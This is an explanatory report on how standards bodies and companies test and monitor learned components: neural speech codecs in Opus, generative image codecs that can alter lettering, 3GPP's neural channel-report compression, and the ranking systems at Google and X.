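In the most common kind of listening test, people rate a recording without hearing the original. If the codec produces a clear "veal", they cannot know that the speaker said "feel". They also judge each recording against the others in the same session, so a score depends partly on what else they heard. One shortcoming of current practice, according to Lechler (2025) in *A Comprehensive Listening Test Battery for ML Audio Codec Evaluation*, is that such tests do not usually assess intelligibility. Leschanowsky, Lakshminarayana and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Neural Speech Codec Intelligibility with SITool*, found that most evaluations of neural speech codecs concentrate on overall quality.

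PESQ, a long-established automatic score, compares the output with the original recording, and it underrates generative codecs whose output differs from the original but sounds just as good. A low score may therefore reflect a changed word or a difference that doesn't matter. Lechler and Wojcicki considered the newer automatic measures promising but left them out because nobody yet knows how well they work across different codecs.

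The proposed alternative gives listeners the original for comparison when they rate quality, and uses a separate rhyme test to check individual speech sounds. The quality test uses 100 clean recordings of 100 people, including children and speakers with a range of accents. Another 90 recordings contain noise or echo, and 20 have people talking at once, which can make a codec suppress one of the voices. The rhyme test is repeated with steady background noise because several good codecs may score equally well on clean speech. *Crowdsourced multilingual speech intelligibility testing* (2024), on which the rhyme test builds, showed how to run such tests with online volunteers instead of in an expensive laboratory. Recordings are available in five languages, but the current tests are mostly in English.

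In November 2025, members of the IETF's group on machine learning for audio coding supported adopting this method by 17 votes to none, with one giving no opinion, according to IETF minutes (2025).

Even this method would miss rare errors. At 150 words a minute, a codec that changed one word in a thousand would change one about every seven minutes, which could matter a great deal in a call to a doctor. But listeners score only 94.9 on uncompressed recordings, so their own mistakes would hide an error rate that low. Testers also have not yet settled how to measure DRED under packet loss, the only condition in which it operates. The table shows how well people understand speech made entirely by DRED, not what happens when it supplies half a word in the middle of a sentence.

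### What the IETF group fixes in the standard

The group's proposals for DRED and for speech enhancement take nearly opposite approaches. Both were still drafts in their latest versions, from August and October 2026.

For DRED, the draft fixes the network that recovers the features, including its weights. Manufacturers may simplify its arithmetic if the results stay close enough to the reference, but they may not substitute another network, because someone could easily train one that passes the tests and performs badly elsewhere. In *Deep Redundancy for the Opus Codec*, Valin describes the test of this network as strict and the test of the vocoder as loose, so any vocoder that sounds similar enough should pass. The vocoder test cannot require an exact waveform match, because the features do not specify the waveform.

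Companies can still write their own encoders. This allows improvements, as it does in JPEG AI, but it also means the tests cannot detect when an encoder encodes the wrong speech sound. A decoder that accurately reproduces the mistake would still comply.

For enhancement, Buethe and Valin (2026), in *Integration of Speech Codec Enhancement Algorithms into the Opus Codec*, fix no network at all. Any method may qualify if it passes a set of automatic tests. The main one gives each clip a degradation score with an ordinary decoder, *R*, and with the enhanced decoder, *T*, and computes

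*D* = (*R* − *T*) / (0.1 + √*R*)

A positive *D* means that the enhancement brought the clip closer to the original. To pass, the enhancement must score above −0.5 on every clip and average above −0.052 for each language or type of music. For a clip with *R* = 0.81, the denominator is 1, so *T* could be almost 1.31 and the clip would still meet its limit. The rule therefore permits a noticeable loss on one clip if the average barely falls. Buethe and Valin state that the test is meant to find major failures and cannot judge quality. They recommend listening tests for that but do not require them, and the tests they recommend are quality ratings, not rhyme tests.

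In *Opus Speech Coding Enhancement*, Buethe checked whether the automatic test could detect bad networks, which he made by adding random noise to the weights of good ones. The undamaged networks passed all 24 checks at every data rate. The damaged ones passed at most three at 9 kb/s and above, but 12 to 14 at 6 kb/s. The test is therefore weakest at the low rates where speech needs the most enhancement.

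A separate test covers added high frequencies. In each of four frequency bands, the new sound must be at least as close to the original as silence would be, and more than 90% of clips must pass. At 9 kb/s, 95.4% of clips passed with the good network and 40.8% with the damaged one. The test also exposed a bug in Opus 1.6.1. But Buethe points out that a plausible extension can fail because it differs from the high frequencies actually in the speaker's voice, so the group made the test a recommendation rather than a requirement.

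Two other rules concern words more directly. An enhancement method must never extend the frequency range of telephone-quality sound. If an encoder produces data that an enhanced decoder can turn into recognisable speech, an old decoder must be able to as well. Without the second rule, companies could send less and less data and leave the enhanced decoder to make up the rest.

3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile phones, has been studying an ultra-low-bitrate speech codec, chiefly for calls over distant satellites. A learned design would appeal there because, in the Opus results, DRED at under 2 kb/s scored far higher for quality than ordinary Opus at 6 kb/s. But DRED only fills gaps in a call that otherwise uses ordinary Opus, whereas in a learned satellite codec a neural network might generate all the speech the listener hears.

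### Invented detail in pictures

Lettering is one of JPEG AI's weak points. Esenlik and colleagues list seven automatic measures used to guide its development, but none checks whether a letter stays the same. A barely legible character could also look different on a phone and on a desktop, because any of three different networks may restore the picture from the same file.

Codecs whose training rewards realism, like Apple's PICO, carry a greater risk of producing a convincing wrong letter, which is harder to notice than a smeared one. During training, a second network tries to tell restored pictures from originals, and the codec scores better when its pictures are classified as originals. This adversarial training lets the codec produce crisp hair, grass and fabric from very little compressed data. In human ratings collected by Tatwawadi and colleagues, codecs trained this way or with similar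 generative methods generally beat those that were not, including JPEG AI. But the realism score does not penalize a realistic detail in the wrong place, and the Apple team saw the codec invent details when they used this score without enough weight on matching the original.

Text suffered most, and in the team's example it became illegible. They added a special term to the training objective to protect it:

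- An existing text detector marks the areas of each training picture that contain lettering.
- Inside those areas, the objective penalises every difference from the original pixels heavily.
- The reward for realism counts for less there.

With 2,300 images of text added to a training set of roughly 118,000 others, the average pixel error in text areas fell from 0.0093 to 0.0046 on about 100 test images with small lettering.

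Halving the pixel error is an improvement, but it does not show how many characters changed. In small type, a 6 and an 8 differ by only a few pixels, so a codec could have a low average error and still swap them occasionally. The training also protects only the text that the detector finds. Kriesel's check on the Xerox scanners, the visual counterpart of the rhyme test, was closer to what a user needs to know. He printed a page of numbers, scanned it, ran character recognition on the scan and compared the result with the original. He then looked at each difference by hand, because the recognition software also made mistakes.

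Human ratings might not reveal swapped characters either. In Apple's study, 610 people made 74,925 comparisons, each time choosing between two compressed versions of an image shown beside the original. They could have spotted a changed digit, but they were judging whole pictures, mostly photographs. The study then combined their choices into one rating for each codec at each quality level, so one wrong house number in one picture would hardly change that rating.

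Returning to pixel accuracy would give up much of the benefit. In the same study, the codecs that did best on a standard measure of pixel error needed two to three times as much data to look equally good to people. PICO's text term is a compromise that enforces accuracy where a small error changes the meaning and allows some invention in textures such as grass. Faces and medical images are harder to divide this way, because a small mark may be either texture or the detail a viewer is looking for.

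Nora Hofer and Rainer Böhme, who study image forensics, have proposed the name "miscompressions" for compression errors that leave a picture looking flawless but change what it shows. In their 2024 classification, they separately flag errors that alter symbols such as letters and digits, because these are likely to do the most harm.

### Effects on evidence

Kriesel, who called his own legal analysis amateurish, argued that scans from the affected Xerox machines had lost their value as evidence even where no digit was wrong. Nobody could prove what the original page had shown wherever the encoder had reused a patch, he reasoned. With JBIG2, an expert can at least see from the file which patches the encoder reused. With a learned codec, a network produces every pixel, and the file does not separate what the camera recorded from what the network supplied.

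Learned compression also interferes with tools for detecting fakes. In 2024, Edoardo Cannas and colleagues tested leading detectors on genuine photographs compressed with JPEG AI. The detectors raised more false alarms because the codec leaves traces similar to those left by image generators and by editing that combines parts of several pictures. An investigator who trusted such a detector could dismiss a real photograph as fake because of the format a phone saved it in.

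## The plan to specify a neural network in the mobile phone standard

A base station can aim its signal at a phone if the phone regularly reports the state of the radio channel between them. 3GPP is preparing to let a neural network in the phone encode this report and another in the base station decode it. The maker of a photo codec can train the encoder and decoder together, but different companies usually make the phone and the base station. Their networks have to share a code that nobody designed, and one proposal is to specify a trained network in the standard.

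### How a phone reports its channel

A base station sends the same data from many antennas at slightly different strengths and timings, so that the waves add up at the phone and partly cancel elsewhere. The best pattern depends on the walls and vehicles that reflect the waves, and it varies across the frequency band. The base station therefore transmits known reference signals, and the phone measures how they arrive, calculates the best pattern and reports it. Engineers call this report channel state information (CSI) feedback.

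With 32 antenna ports and 18 sub-bands (slices of the frequency band), a pattern has 576 settings. Each setting is two numbers, so a full report would contain 1,152, far too many to send often. Older methods use codebooks, which are published sets of allowed patterns. Under Type I, the phone picks a beam from a fixed grid and sends its index. Under the later eType II, the phone describes the pattern as a weighted mix of several beams, which is more accurate but takes more bits.

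In the learned version, the phone's encoder turns the 1,152 numbers into a list of between 32 and 192. It rounds each to one of four values (1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8) and sends it as two bits. The base station's decoder turns the list back into a pattern. Developers judge the result by its squared generalized cosine similarity, or SGCS. For one sub-band this is

SGCS = |*w*ᴴ*v*|² / (‖*w*‖² ‖*v*‖²)

where *w* is the original pattern, *v* is the restored one, and *w*ᴴ*v* measures how far they line up. A perfect match scores 1, and two patterns with nothing in common score 0. The score is roughly the share of the best possible signal power that reaches the phone. In ZTE's results, which appear in 3GPP's *FL summary 1 on CSI compression via two-sided model* (2026), it rose from 0.745 with 64 bits to 0.819 with 128 and 0.917 with 384 for the strongest data stream.

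Nobody decides what each number in a learned report stands for. A base station can interpret the report only with a decoder trained to match the encoder, whereas any maker's base station can look up a Type I index in the published codebook. Small differences in arithmetic matter less here than in JPEG AI, whose compressed data needs bit-exact decoding. The base station can always read the two-bit values, so rounding inside its decoder only shifts the beam slightly.

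### Two studies before the work item

3GPP issues its specifications in numbered releases. It studied learned compression in Releases 18 and 19 before approving it for standardization in Release 20, according to *Demonstrating Interoperable Channel State Feedback Compression with Machine Learning* (2025). *AI/ML based CSI Compression*, a set of technical notes in Chinese, attributes the slow start to unclear gains in the Release 18 evaluations, heavy models, and the difficulty of coordinating phones with networks. The notes estimate that learned reports need about half as many bits as eType II.

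Release 19 did bring neural networks into the standard for other tasks. 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0*, the release's general description of the radio network, lists beam management, channel prediction and positioning. A network for channel prediction can run entirely inside the phone, so its maker does not have to agree on a code with anyone else.

3GPP approved the Release 20 work item in June 2025. It covers only the simplest form of compression, in which the encoder compresses each report without using earlier ones.

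### Matching a phone to a rival's base station

Training both networks together gives the best match, but one company would need to hold both. 3GPP has considered several alternatives, defined in its *Moderator's summary for AI 9.3.1.3* (2025). The two main ones build on a published network, and a third uses only examples.

| Route | What the standard fixes | What the network side gives the phone side |
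|---|---|---|
| Reference model ("Direction C") | The structure and weights of an encoder, a decoder or both | Nothing further |
| Parameter exchange ("3a-1") | The structure of the encoder | The encoder's trained weights |
| Dataset exchange ("4-1") | The format of a dataset | Channel patterns, each with the code that the network side's encoder gives it |

A reference model is the simplest option to use, because every company can build and test against the same network. But everyone depends on weights that a committee chose and that can't be improved without changing the standard. Parameter exchange lets each base station maker retrain its own pair of networks and send the new encoder weights to phone makers. All the companies still have to use the same encoder structure.

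With dataset exchange, the phone maker can train an encoder to reproduce the codes in the examples, or first build a stand-in for the rival's decoder and then train an encoder to work with it. Either method may lose some accuracy. 3GPP's *FL summary # 1 for inter-vendor training collaboration* (2025) quotes the Release 18 comparisons with joint training. When the shared codes were already rounded, three companies lost at most about 1%, while three others lost between 1.5% and 5.1%. With unrounded codes, two companies lost at most 0.1% and another lost 2%. Losses were generally larger when the two sides used different types of network.

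Companies resisted sharing models mainly because they treat the designs as proprietary. In October 2025, Huawei, Ericsson and Panasonic opposed sharing the model's structure or other aspects of its design. ZTE objected even to disclosing how the encoder divides up its input. The chair's compromise proposal included a note that the network side should not have to disclose proprietary information. Dataset exchange protects the design most, since the phone maker sees only inputs and outputs. Parameter exchange reveals a working encoder, although the decoder can stay secret.

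Network operators had reasons to want more openness. An operator that buys base stations from one company and serves phones from many others has to deal with the complaints when a phone and a base station do not work together. According to 3GPP papers, some operators asked for an open format and a known structure when weights are sent from the network side to phones, and for control over when the transfer happens.

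Both kinds of exchange also need a label, called a "pairing ID", that identifies the dataset or weights behind an encoder. A phone can use it to check whether it has an encoder that works with the base station it is connecting to. If a base station maker retrains its decoder and existing phones' encoders no longer work with it, the new decoder needs a new ID. As of October 2025, companies had not agreed whether a compatible update should keep the old ID.

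RAN4, the 3GPP group that sets performance requirements and tests, told the December 2025 plenary that a reference model was feasible. Huawei pointed out that the group had not yet settled which configurations to support and had not begun its evaluations. Huawei supported only dataset exchange, ZTE wanted a reference model and parameter exchange, and CATT supported all three. 3GPP's *(DRAFT) Reply LS on specification of dataset and model parameters exchange* (2025) kept all three options but added that this did not mean all of them would be part of 6G.

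The exchanges were to run between companies' servers instead of over the radio link, so other 3GPP groups had to choose the server route. In December, 3GPP's draft *Reply LS on specification of dataset and model parameters exchange* (2025) proposed either postponing the decision to June 2026 or moving part of the work into the study of 6G. It is uncertain which option 3GPP chose or what it decided in June.

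### What RAN4 has to specify

A standards group has to agree on much more than a list of weights to publish a learned component. Ericsson's draft "way forward" (WF) for the May 2026 meeting in Dalian, China, 3GPP's *WF on [119][214] NR_AIML_air_Ph2* (2026), records how far RAN4 had got.

The group first needs training data, so under the draft, companies pool simulated channels covering city, suburban and rural areas and three standard models of a radio link. For each combination of settings, a company supplies 25,000 samples from simulations of whole networks or 10,000 from simulations of single links. A company that covered every first-priority case with 16 and 32 antenna ports would contribute 800,000 network samples and 480,000 link samples. The group sets aside 10% of the data for testing.

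Simulation lets the companies control what the dataset contains and avoids collecting users' data. 3GPP has yet to settle where it may get training data for its learned satellite speech codec, according to What the Spec's *What it did, and what the record will not say*. But a simulated dataset contains only the effects that the simulators model. Apple and Ericsson asked for realistic channel estimation in the link simulations, so that the data would include the errors phones make when measuring a channel. The phone maker vivo wanted three quarters of the data to come from network simulations to maintain performance in real use, while Samsung proposed half. Under the agreed sample sizes, a company that supplied all the cases above would draw 62.5% of its data from network simulations.

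The baseline encoder is a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots. It describes each sub-band with 64 numbers. Each of its four layers has an attention step, which combines information from different sub-bands, and a feed-forward step, which processes each sub-band separately. A worksheet in an earlier draft from 3GPP (2026) counts the weights for 32 antenna ports and 18 sub-bands:

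| Part | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in one layer | 4 × (64 × 64 + 64) | 16,640 |
| Feed-forward step in one layer | (64 × 256 + 256) + (256 × 64 + 64) | 33,088 |
| Two steps that rescale the numbers in one layer | 2 × (64 + 64) | 256 |
| One complete layer | 16,640 + 33,088 + 256 | 49,984 |
| Four layers | 4 × 49,984 | 199,936 |
| Input stage | 2 × 32 × 64 + 64 | 4,160 |
| Output stage | 18 × 64 × 64 + 64 | 73,792 |
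| Whole encoder | 199,936 + 4,160 + 73,792 | 277,888 |

This total assumes that the encoder sends 64 numbers. For the longest list, 192 numbers, the output stage would need 221,376 weights and the whole encoder 425,472. Apple counted about 427,000 for its version. Both encoder totals are much closer to RAN4's target limit of 500,000 weights for phones. RAN4 also set a target limit of 8 million arithmetic operations per report.

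Nobody could derive the number of layers from an understanding of the task, so companies tried different sizes and compared scores. 3GPP's *Ad-hoc minutes for [119][214] NR_AIML_air_Ph2* (2026) records their positions. Oppo found that two layers did nearly as well as four. Qualcomm and MediaTek saw little difference between three and four, but MediaTek thought two was not enough. Samsung preferred four because it saw losses with longer lists. The draft made four the baseline and left open whether two or three might be enough. Makers of test equipment worried that a larger decoder would take too long to run.

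RAN4 also has to decide how to write down the weights. One proposal spells out each calculation in the specification, and another uses ONNX, an open file format for neural networks. RAN4 left open whether to store each weight as a 16-bit or a 32-bit number. The main concern is that test laboratories reach the same verdict on the same phone. Storage space matters less, because the 277,888 weights take up about 0.56 megabytes at 16 bits and 1.1 megabytes at 32 bits.

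RAN4 had agreed on 8-bit integers for the weights and planned to use them in the test decoder. In May, some participants questioned whether the standard needed an 8-bit version. The group decided to check whether equipment makers needed it for reproducible tests. If every tester gives similar scores whatever format it uses, the group can drop the question.

The group would like one network to handle different numbers of antennas, sub-bands and bits. A network trained for several configurations usually does somewhat worse in each than one trained for that configuration alone. The draft discusses accepting the shared network if its SGCS is less than "[5] %" lower. Square brackets mark a provisional value in 3GPP papers, and the companies had not agreed on this value or on the rule.

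One version of the rule averages the loss over related configurations. Suppose the shared network loses 2% in five configurations and 18% in the sixth. The average is about 4.7%, so the network would pass, although customers with the sixth configuration would have much worse reports. Apple proposed a safer criterion for a related decision about how to vary the number of bits. It would compare the methods by their worst result across 14 configurations.

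Nine companies preferred a separate model for 64 and 128 antenna ports, but the group did not agree on one. The draft left these questions to RAN4's next meeting, along with the question of whether to consider robustness when choosing the final weights. It is uncertain what RAN4 has decided since May.

### Trials with Nokia and Rohde & Schwarz

Qualcomm, which makes radio chips for phones, has shown with several partners that separately developed neural networks can work together. It first demonstrated this over the air with Nokia Bell Labs in 2024, using a reference phone and a prototype base station. Qualcomm trained its encoder first and gave Nokia a dataset of the encoder's inputs and outputs, which Nokia used to build a decoder. In a later trial, they reversed the order. Performance differed by a few percentage points.

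Nokia's *Demonstrating the value of interoperable multi-vendor AI in wireless networks* reports later results, including throughput 15% to 95% higher than with Type I feedback, depending on the location. A single model trained on varied data did about as well as models trained for individual sites. At four positions in a building left out of its training data, its throughput was within 1% of that of a version trained with data from the building. This is encouraging evidence that the networks can handle new places, but three sites cannot represent the range of places where people use phones.

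Rohde & Schwarz, which makes test equipment, built a decoder for a laboratory instrument that simulates the network. Qualcomm again supplied the encoder, and each company trained its own neural network using agreed reference models. Electronics360's *Rohde & Schwarz successfully validates ML-enhanced channel-state information feedback with Qualcomm* (2025) reports a 51% gain in throughput over Type I feedback with wideband precoding, which applies one pattern to the whole frequency band.

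Both trials therefore used Type I, the less detailed of the older methods, as their baseline, and the Rohde & Schwarz comparison also left out the ability to adjust the pattern for each sub-band. The gains show that the combined systems worked well, but not how much better learned compression is than eType II, which RAN4 uses as its benchmark. Qualcomm and Keysight did compare learned compression with eType II in a laboratory, and Pipeline reports that the learned method represented the channel more efficiently within a fixed limit on feedback.

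In *Large Scale AI CSI Compression for 6G FR3*, Samsung Research trained a compression model for a proposed 6G band entirely on synthetic channels, then tested it over the air without further training. RAN4's model will need the same kind of test because its pooled dataset is also simulated.

### Tests, monitoring and fallback

The plan relies on three safeguards that do not require an explanation of the code: a test before sale, monitoring in use, and a return to the older codebook when performance is poor.

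To test phones, RAN4 intends to specify a complete decoder that every maker of test equipment installs. The tester decodes the reports a phone sends and measures the resulting performance. In a rejected alternative, equipment makers would have trained their own decoders from a fixed structure and a common dataset. According to a 3GPP status paper, those decoders might themselves need validation. With one specified decoder, a failed test is more likely to be caused by the phone.

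Passing the tests will show that an encoder works with the test decoder, but a base station maker may use a different decoder. RAN4 also agreed to train the network for up to four simultaneous data streams but to set performance requirements for only two, so the tests will cover less than the network is trained to do. Huawei suggested defining the required benefit as either matching eType II's throughput with fewer bits or exceeding it without using more bits.

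Once a phone is in use, the base station can instruct it to also report a pattern through an older codebook, then compare that report with the decoder's output. These extra reports use up some of the bits that compression saves, and the codebook version is itself approximate. The phone could instead do the monitoring and report a score, but it would have to estimate the output of a rival company's decoder.

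If the score falls too low, the network can switch the phone back to the codebook, a convenient fallback because phones already need it. A wrong beam usually means a slower connection, so a short delay before the switch does little damage. In 2025, while working on Release 19's learned features, RAN4 gave low priority to rules on how quickly a phone must fall back. One contribution proposed testing the decision to switch by changing the conditions and checking that performance improves after the switch.

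### Disputes over new conditions and updates

According to a draft 3GPP study report, RAN4's stated aim is to prevent phones from passing the test and then performing poorly in the field. Companies disagreed about how to do this. Their arguments are in 3GPP's *Topic summary for [116][132]NR_AIML_air_part2* (2025), which Ericsson compiled for an August 2025 meeting.

Nokia wanted compression tests to vary the surroundings, the mix of indoor and outdoor users, the carrier frequency and the antenna arrangement. But it opposed a mixed dataset for testing generalisation, arguing that the purpose was to test the phone's function, not the AI model. Huawei said any such dataset should stay fixed. China Mobile suggested more than one test for each capability if the capabilities were broadly defined.

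A fixed dataset would give laboratories repeatable results, but phone makers could train their encoders to do well on it. Nokia's varied conditions would make this harder but require more tests. These tests would still cover only differences that somebody had thought to include, a limitation that also affects the AMLAS safety method.

A phone maker can replace the encoder through a software update after the phone has passed its test. Apple said the two options were to test each update before activation, which is slow and expensive, or to monitor it afterwards, which can raise false alarms or detect a fault late. It proposed laboratory tests for major updates, such as a new network structure or a large change in the training data, and monitoring alone for minor ones. Standby models would run in the background on live inputs, so that faults could appear before anyone relied on them.

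Apple's division is practical, but it sorts updates mainly by what the maker changed. As with any retraining, an update that counts as minor could still change how the phone behaves in conditions the earlier test covered. The problem would then have to be found through monitoring.

Ericsson said it was not yet obvious whether monitoring could usefully identify the behaviour of an individual model, or work between different companies' equipment. The Korea Testing Laboratory raised a more basic difficulty: an operator may not know when a phone's new model takes effect. It proposed that phones send a signal marking the change, so that operators do not mix measurements from before and after. With compression, the base station's decoder may change too, and a low score for the encoder and decoder together would not show which company had to repair its neural network.

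## Search and feed ranking

Reasonable people would put the results for "best laptop" in different orders, so engineers can't check a search ranking against a single correct answer, as they can check a decoded channel report against the original. A company that uses a neural network to rank pages or posts therefore has to decide what counts as a fault before it can look for one. Google and X have both disclosed how much of their ranking they leave to neural networks, Google mainly in court and X by publishing code.

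### Google's hand-built signals

Google's search leaders resisted machine learning for years. In 2008 the computer scientist Anand Rajaraman described a conversation with Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research. Norvig said Google had a machine-learned ranking formula at least as good as the one its engineers had built by hand, but the search team feared it would fail badly on searches unlike its training data. In 2011 Edmond Lau, a former Google engineer, wrote that Amit Singhal, who ran the ranking team, disliked machine learning partly because it was hard to work out why one result ranked above another.

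Pandu Nayak, Google's head of search quality, testified in October 2023 in the US government's antitrust case against the company. He described a "deeply philosophical position" that engineers must understand in detail how their systems work (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Morning Session)*, 2023). Searches regularly went wrong, and engineers wanted to trace each failure to its cause. Google began to use machine learning much more in 2015, but only in parts of the process.

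| Stage | Pages left | How Google chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Hundreds of billions | It stores a list of the pages that contain each word |
| Retrieval | Tens of thousands | It finds pages that appear on the lists for all the words in the search, and a network called RankEmbed adds a few more |
| First ranking | Several hundred | Mostly hand-built signals score each page |
| Final ranking | About ten on the first screen | Neural networks adjust the scores |

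Google uses more than 100 basic signals, which are numbers that describe a page or how well it suits a search. Three of the most important measure the words on the page, the text of links that point to it, and how long people who clicked on it stayed before returning to the results. Another signal, Navboost, uses a table of which results people clicked for each search over the past 13 months.

Google's lawyers and their expert witness interviewed Google engineers in early 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), engineers hand-craft almost every signal except RankBrain and DeepRank, two neural networks. To hand-craft a signal, an engineer typically chooses a simple curve, such as one that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, and fits it to clicks and ratings. The fitted curve has a few numbers with clear meanings,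 such as the point at which extra links stop helping.

Google then combines the basic signals into a handful of larger ones:

larger signal = *c*₁ log(*s*₁) + *c*₂ log(*s*₂) + …

where each *s* is a basic signal and each *c* sets how much it counts. Engineers design the signals so that raising one always moves a page in the same direction. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), Nayak demonstrates an internal debugging window that lists the results of a search with a score for every larger signal. An engineer can pick any two results and see which signals put one above the other.

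This helps with faults like the one Nayak described in an early signal, which compared how often people saw a link with how often they clicked it. People tend to click the first result because it is first, so the signal favored pages that already ranked high. Once engineers understood this feedback loop, one of them changed the calculation to allow for position. Google also had to deal with content farms, which paid students 50 cents an article and published thousands on each topic. Links and clicks did not reveal how poor the articles were, so Google developed new signals for site quality.

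### Where the networks come in

RankBrain, introduced in 2015, was the biggest improvement to search that Nayak could remember. It scores how well a page suits a search, and because it represents words with similar meanings by similar numbers, it can apply what it learned from one search to another with different wording. But it ignores word order, so it treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same search. DeepRank, a transformer, takes word order into account. For the search "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy", Google used to return a page about filling prescriptions. With DeepRank, it returned one about whether a friend or relative may collect a prescription.

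Google uses these networks' outputs as extra signals, balanced against page quality and other signals, and does not let the networks produce the final order alone. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), which covers the same afternoon, Nayak agrees that RankBrain adjusts the scores of only the top 20 or 30 results, partly because it is too expensive to run on hundreds of pages. According to an internal slide from 2019 that the government's lawyer read out, Google was not handing ranking over to deep learning entirely, because it was "still a black box". Nayak added that ranking would become very hard to control if Google gave such systems overall charge of it.

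If DeepRank pushes a bad page to the top, the debugging window can show engineers that DeepRank was responsible, but not why it ranked the page so highly. They can then reduce its influence or strengthen another signal. Nayak was confident that the network had learned something about language and something about the world, but said he would be "hard-pressed" to be more precise. Limiting RankBrain to 30 results protects users less than it might seem, because few people look any further.

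Google has tried to make the networks easier to understand. Its engineers found that they could break DeepRank's output into parts that resembled the traditional signals, and that combining these parts with the traditional signals gave better results. A later version, eDeepRank, is meant to make the parts more transparent. Neither set of interview notes includes a test of whether the parts describe what the network does.

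Kim said readable signals gave Google a big advantage over Microsoft. He said Microsoft's engineers used complex machine learning in Bing and then struggled to know where to fix it. Google's own raters scored its results three to four points higher than Bing's on a 100-point scale, but that gap can't show that readable signals work better, because Google also had far more users to learn from. In August 2024 the court held that Google had unlawfully monopolised general search through exclusive contracts with browser developers, phone makers and networks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* (2024).

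Kim and Nayak also had a reason to stress the engineers' skill. When they gave these interviews, Google was arguing that sharing its data would let rivals copy years of work. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia nevertheless ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors, including data used to train RankEmbed. Nayak's 2023 testimony about the reason for caution is harder to dismiss as a legal tactic, since the 2019 slide had already given the same reason.

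By January 2025 Google was rethinking its whole search system, with language models in a more prominent role. It is uncertain how much of the hand-built ranking remained in late 2026.

### X replaces its hand-made inputs

Twitter (now X) published much of its ranking code in March 2023. A neural network called the Heavy Ranker predicted how likely a user was to take each of about 15 actions, such as liking, replying to or reporting a post. The program multiplied each probability by a fixed number and added up the results. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, no major social network had published such a formula before. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists some of the multipliers after an early revision: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 12 for a visit to the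 author's profile that leads to further activity, and 13.5 for a reply.

The Heavy Ranker was already learned, but engineers had designed hundreds of its inputs, or features. A feature might record how often a user had liked the same author's posts. In January 2026 the AI company xAI published a new system in *X For You Feed Algorithm*. Its ranking network, Phoenix, is a transformer adapted from the language model Grok-1, and it makes predictions from the user's recent activity. helloai's *X Just Open Sourced Its Algorithm* quotes xAI as saying it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and most hand-written rules.

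People still set the multipliers. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes about 60 predictions in a later 2026 version and lists many of the multipliers. Its author traced the code with the help of AI. The example below uses five of those multipliers with invented predictions for one user and one post.

| Prediction | Invented value | Multiplier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the post | 10% | 0.5 | 0.050 |
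| Replies | 2% | 5 | 0.100 |
| Copies the link | 0.5% | 20 | 0.100 |
| Time spent looking | 10 seconds | 0.004 per second | 0.040 |
| Reports the post | 0.01% | −234 | −0.023 |
| **Total** | | | **0.267** |

The program then adjusts the total. If the user doesn't follow the author, it multiplies the score by 0.75, which gives 0.200. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score. If the user and the author follow each other, the multiplier for a reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20, which would give this post a score of 0.567 before the other adjustments.

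The program multiplies −234 by the estimated chance that this particular user will report the post, not by the number of reports so far. When the number became public, people on X wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The chance of a report is usually tiny, but small changes in it can greatly affect the total. If Phoenix's estimate rose from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the total in the table would fall from 0.267 to 0.056.

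At both Google and X, the last step of ranking is a readable sum. At Google, an engineer can trace most of the signals in that sum back to words, links or clicks. At X, an engineer can see that a post came first because Phoenix predicted a reply, but has only a neural network to examine to find out why it made that prediction. Faults are easier to reproduce because Phoenix scores each post independently of the other candidates, so an engineer can rerun one prediction and get the same answer whatever else was in the feed.

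X can also check the predictions without knowing how Phoenix computes them. If Phoenix gives a thousand posts a 2% chance of a reply, about 20 should receive one. But X learns the outcomes only for posts it displayed, so it has little evidence about those Phoenix ranked too low to display.

### Gaps in the published code

Twitter chose in 2023 not to release its training data or network weights, according to Social Media Today. Readers could see how the program combined the predictions but could not reproduce any of them. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, also found that key settings and sets of features were missing.

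Even with a complete copy of a ranking system, an outsider could not tell how much a scoring rule changes a post's audience. Twitter's code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two or four, but the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that their audience could have grown by less than twofold or more than fourfold. A higher score brings more viewers, whose reactions change the next round of predictions. Only Twitter could measure the effect, by running an experiment.

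Elon Musk promised in January 2026 to publish updated code every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The May notes in xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) announce a program that outsiders can run from start to finish. It reproduces a real feed only if it includes the network and data that X uses. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI doubted that releasing part of the code would clear up suspicions of political bias, partly because Grok's role in choosing posts was unclear. Outsiders also have less to read now that the hand-made features are gone, because the old code named the facts about a user that its engineers considered important.

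### How companies test a ranking

Google uses a score from 0 to 100, which it calls information satisfaction, as its main substitute for a correct answer. About 16,000 people around the world rate results using a public 160-page guide that covers relevance and reliability. Nayak said that removing Wikipedia from Google would lower the score by about half a point.

In a typical test, an engineer with a new idea reruns 15,000 searches whose results raters have already scored, and raters score only the results that have not appeared before. Most changes affect few results, so these tests require little new scoring. Google's lawyers produced a chart showing 616,386 of them in one category. In slower tests, raters compare the old and new results side by side.

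Google also runs live tests, in which users unknowingly try a change. It often mixes results from two versions into one list and counts the clicks on each version's results. These tests can mislead because people click on sensational headlines even when the page is poor, so relying on clicks alone would promote clickbait. Nayak testified that small improvements in page quality tend to make live test results look worse.

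According to an internal Google slide from 2019, raters have a few minutes to grasp a topic, while users may have years of experience with it. Google therefore ran experiments to link the raters' score to user behavior. When the score fell, people searched less, and the relationship was roughly linear. The analysts warned that it might not stay linear for larger changes than they had tried. The public record doesn't include the size of the effect.

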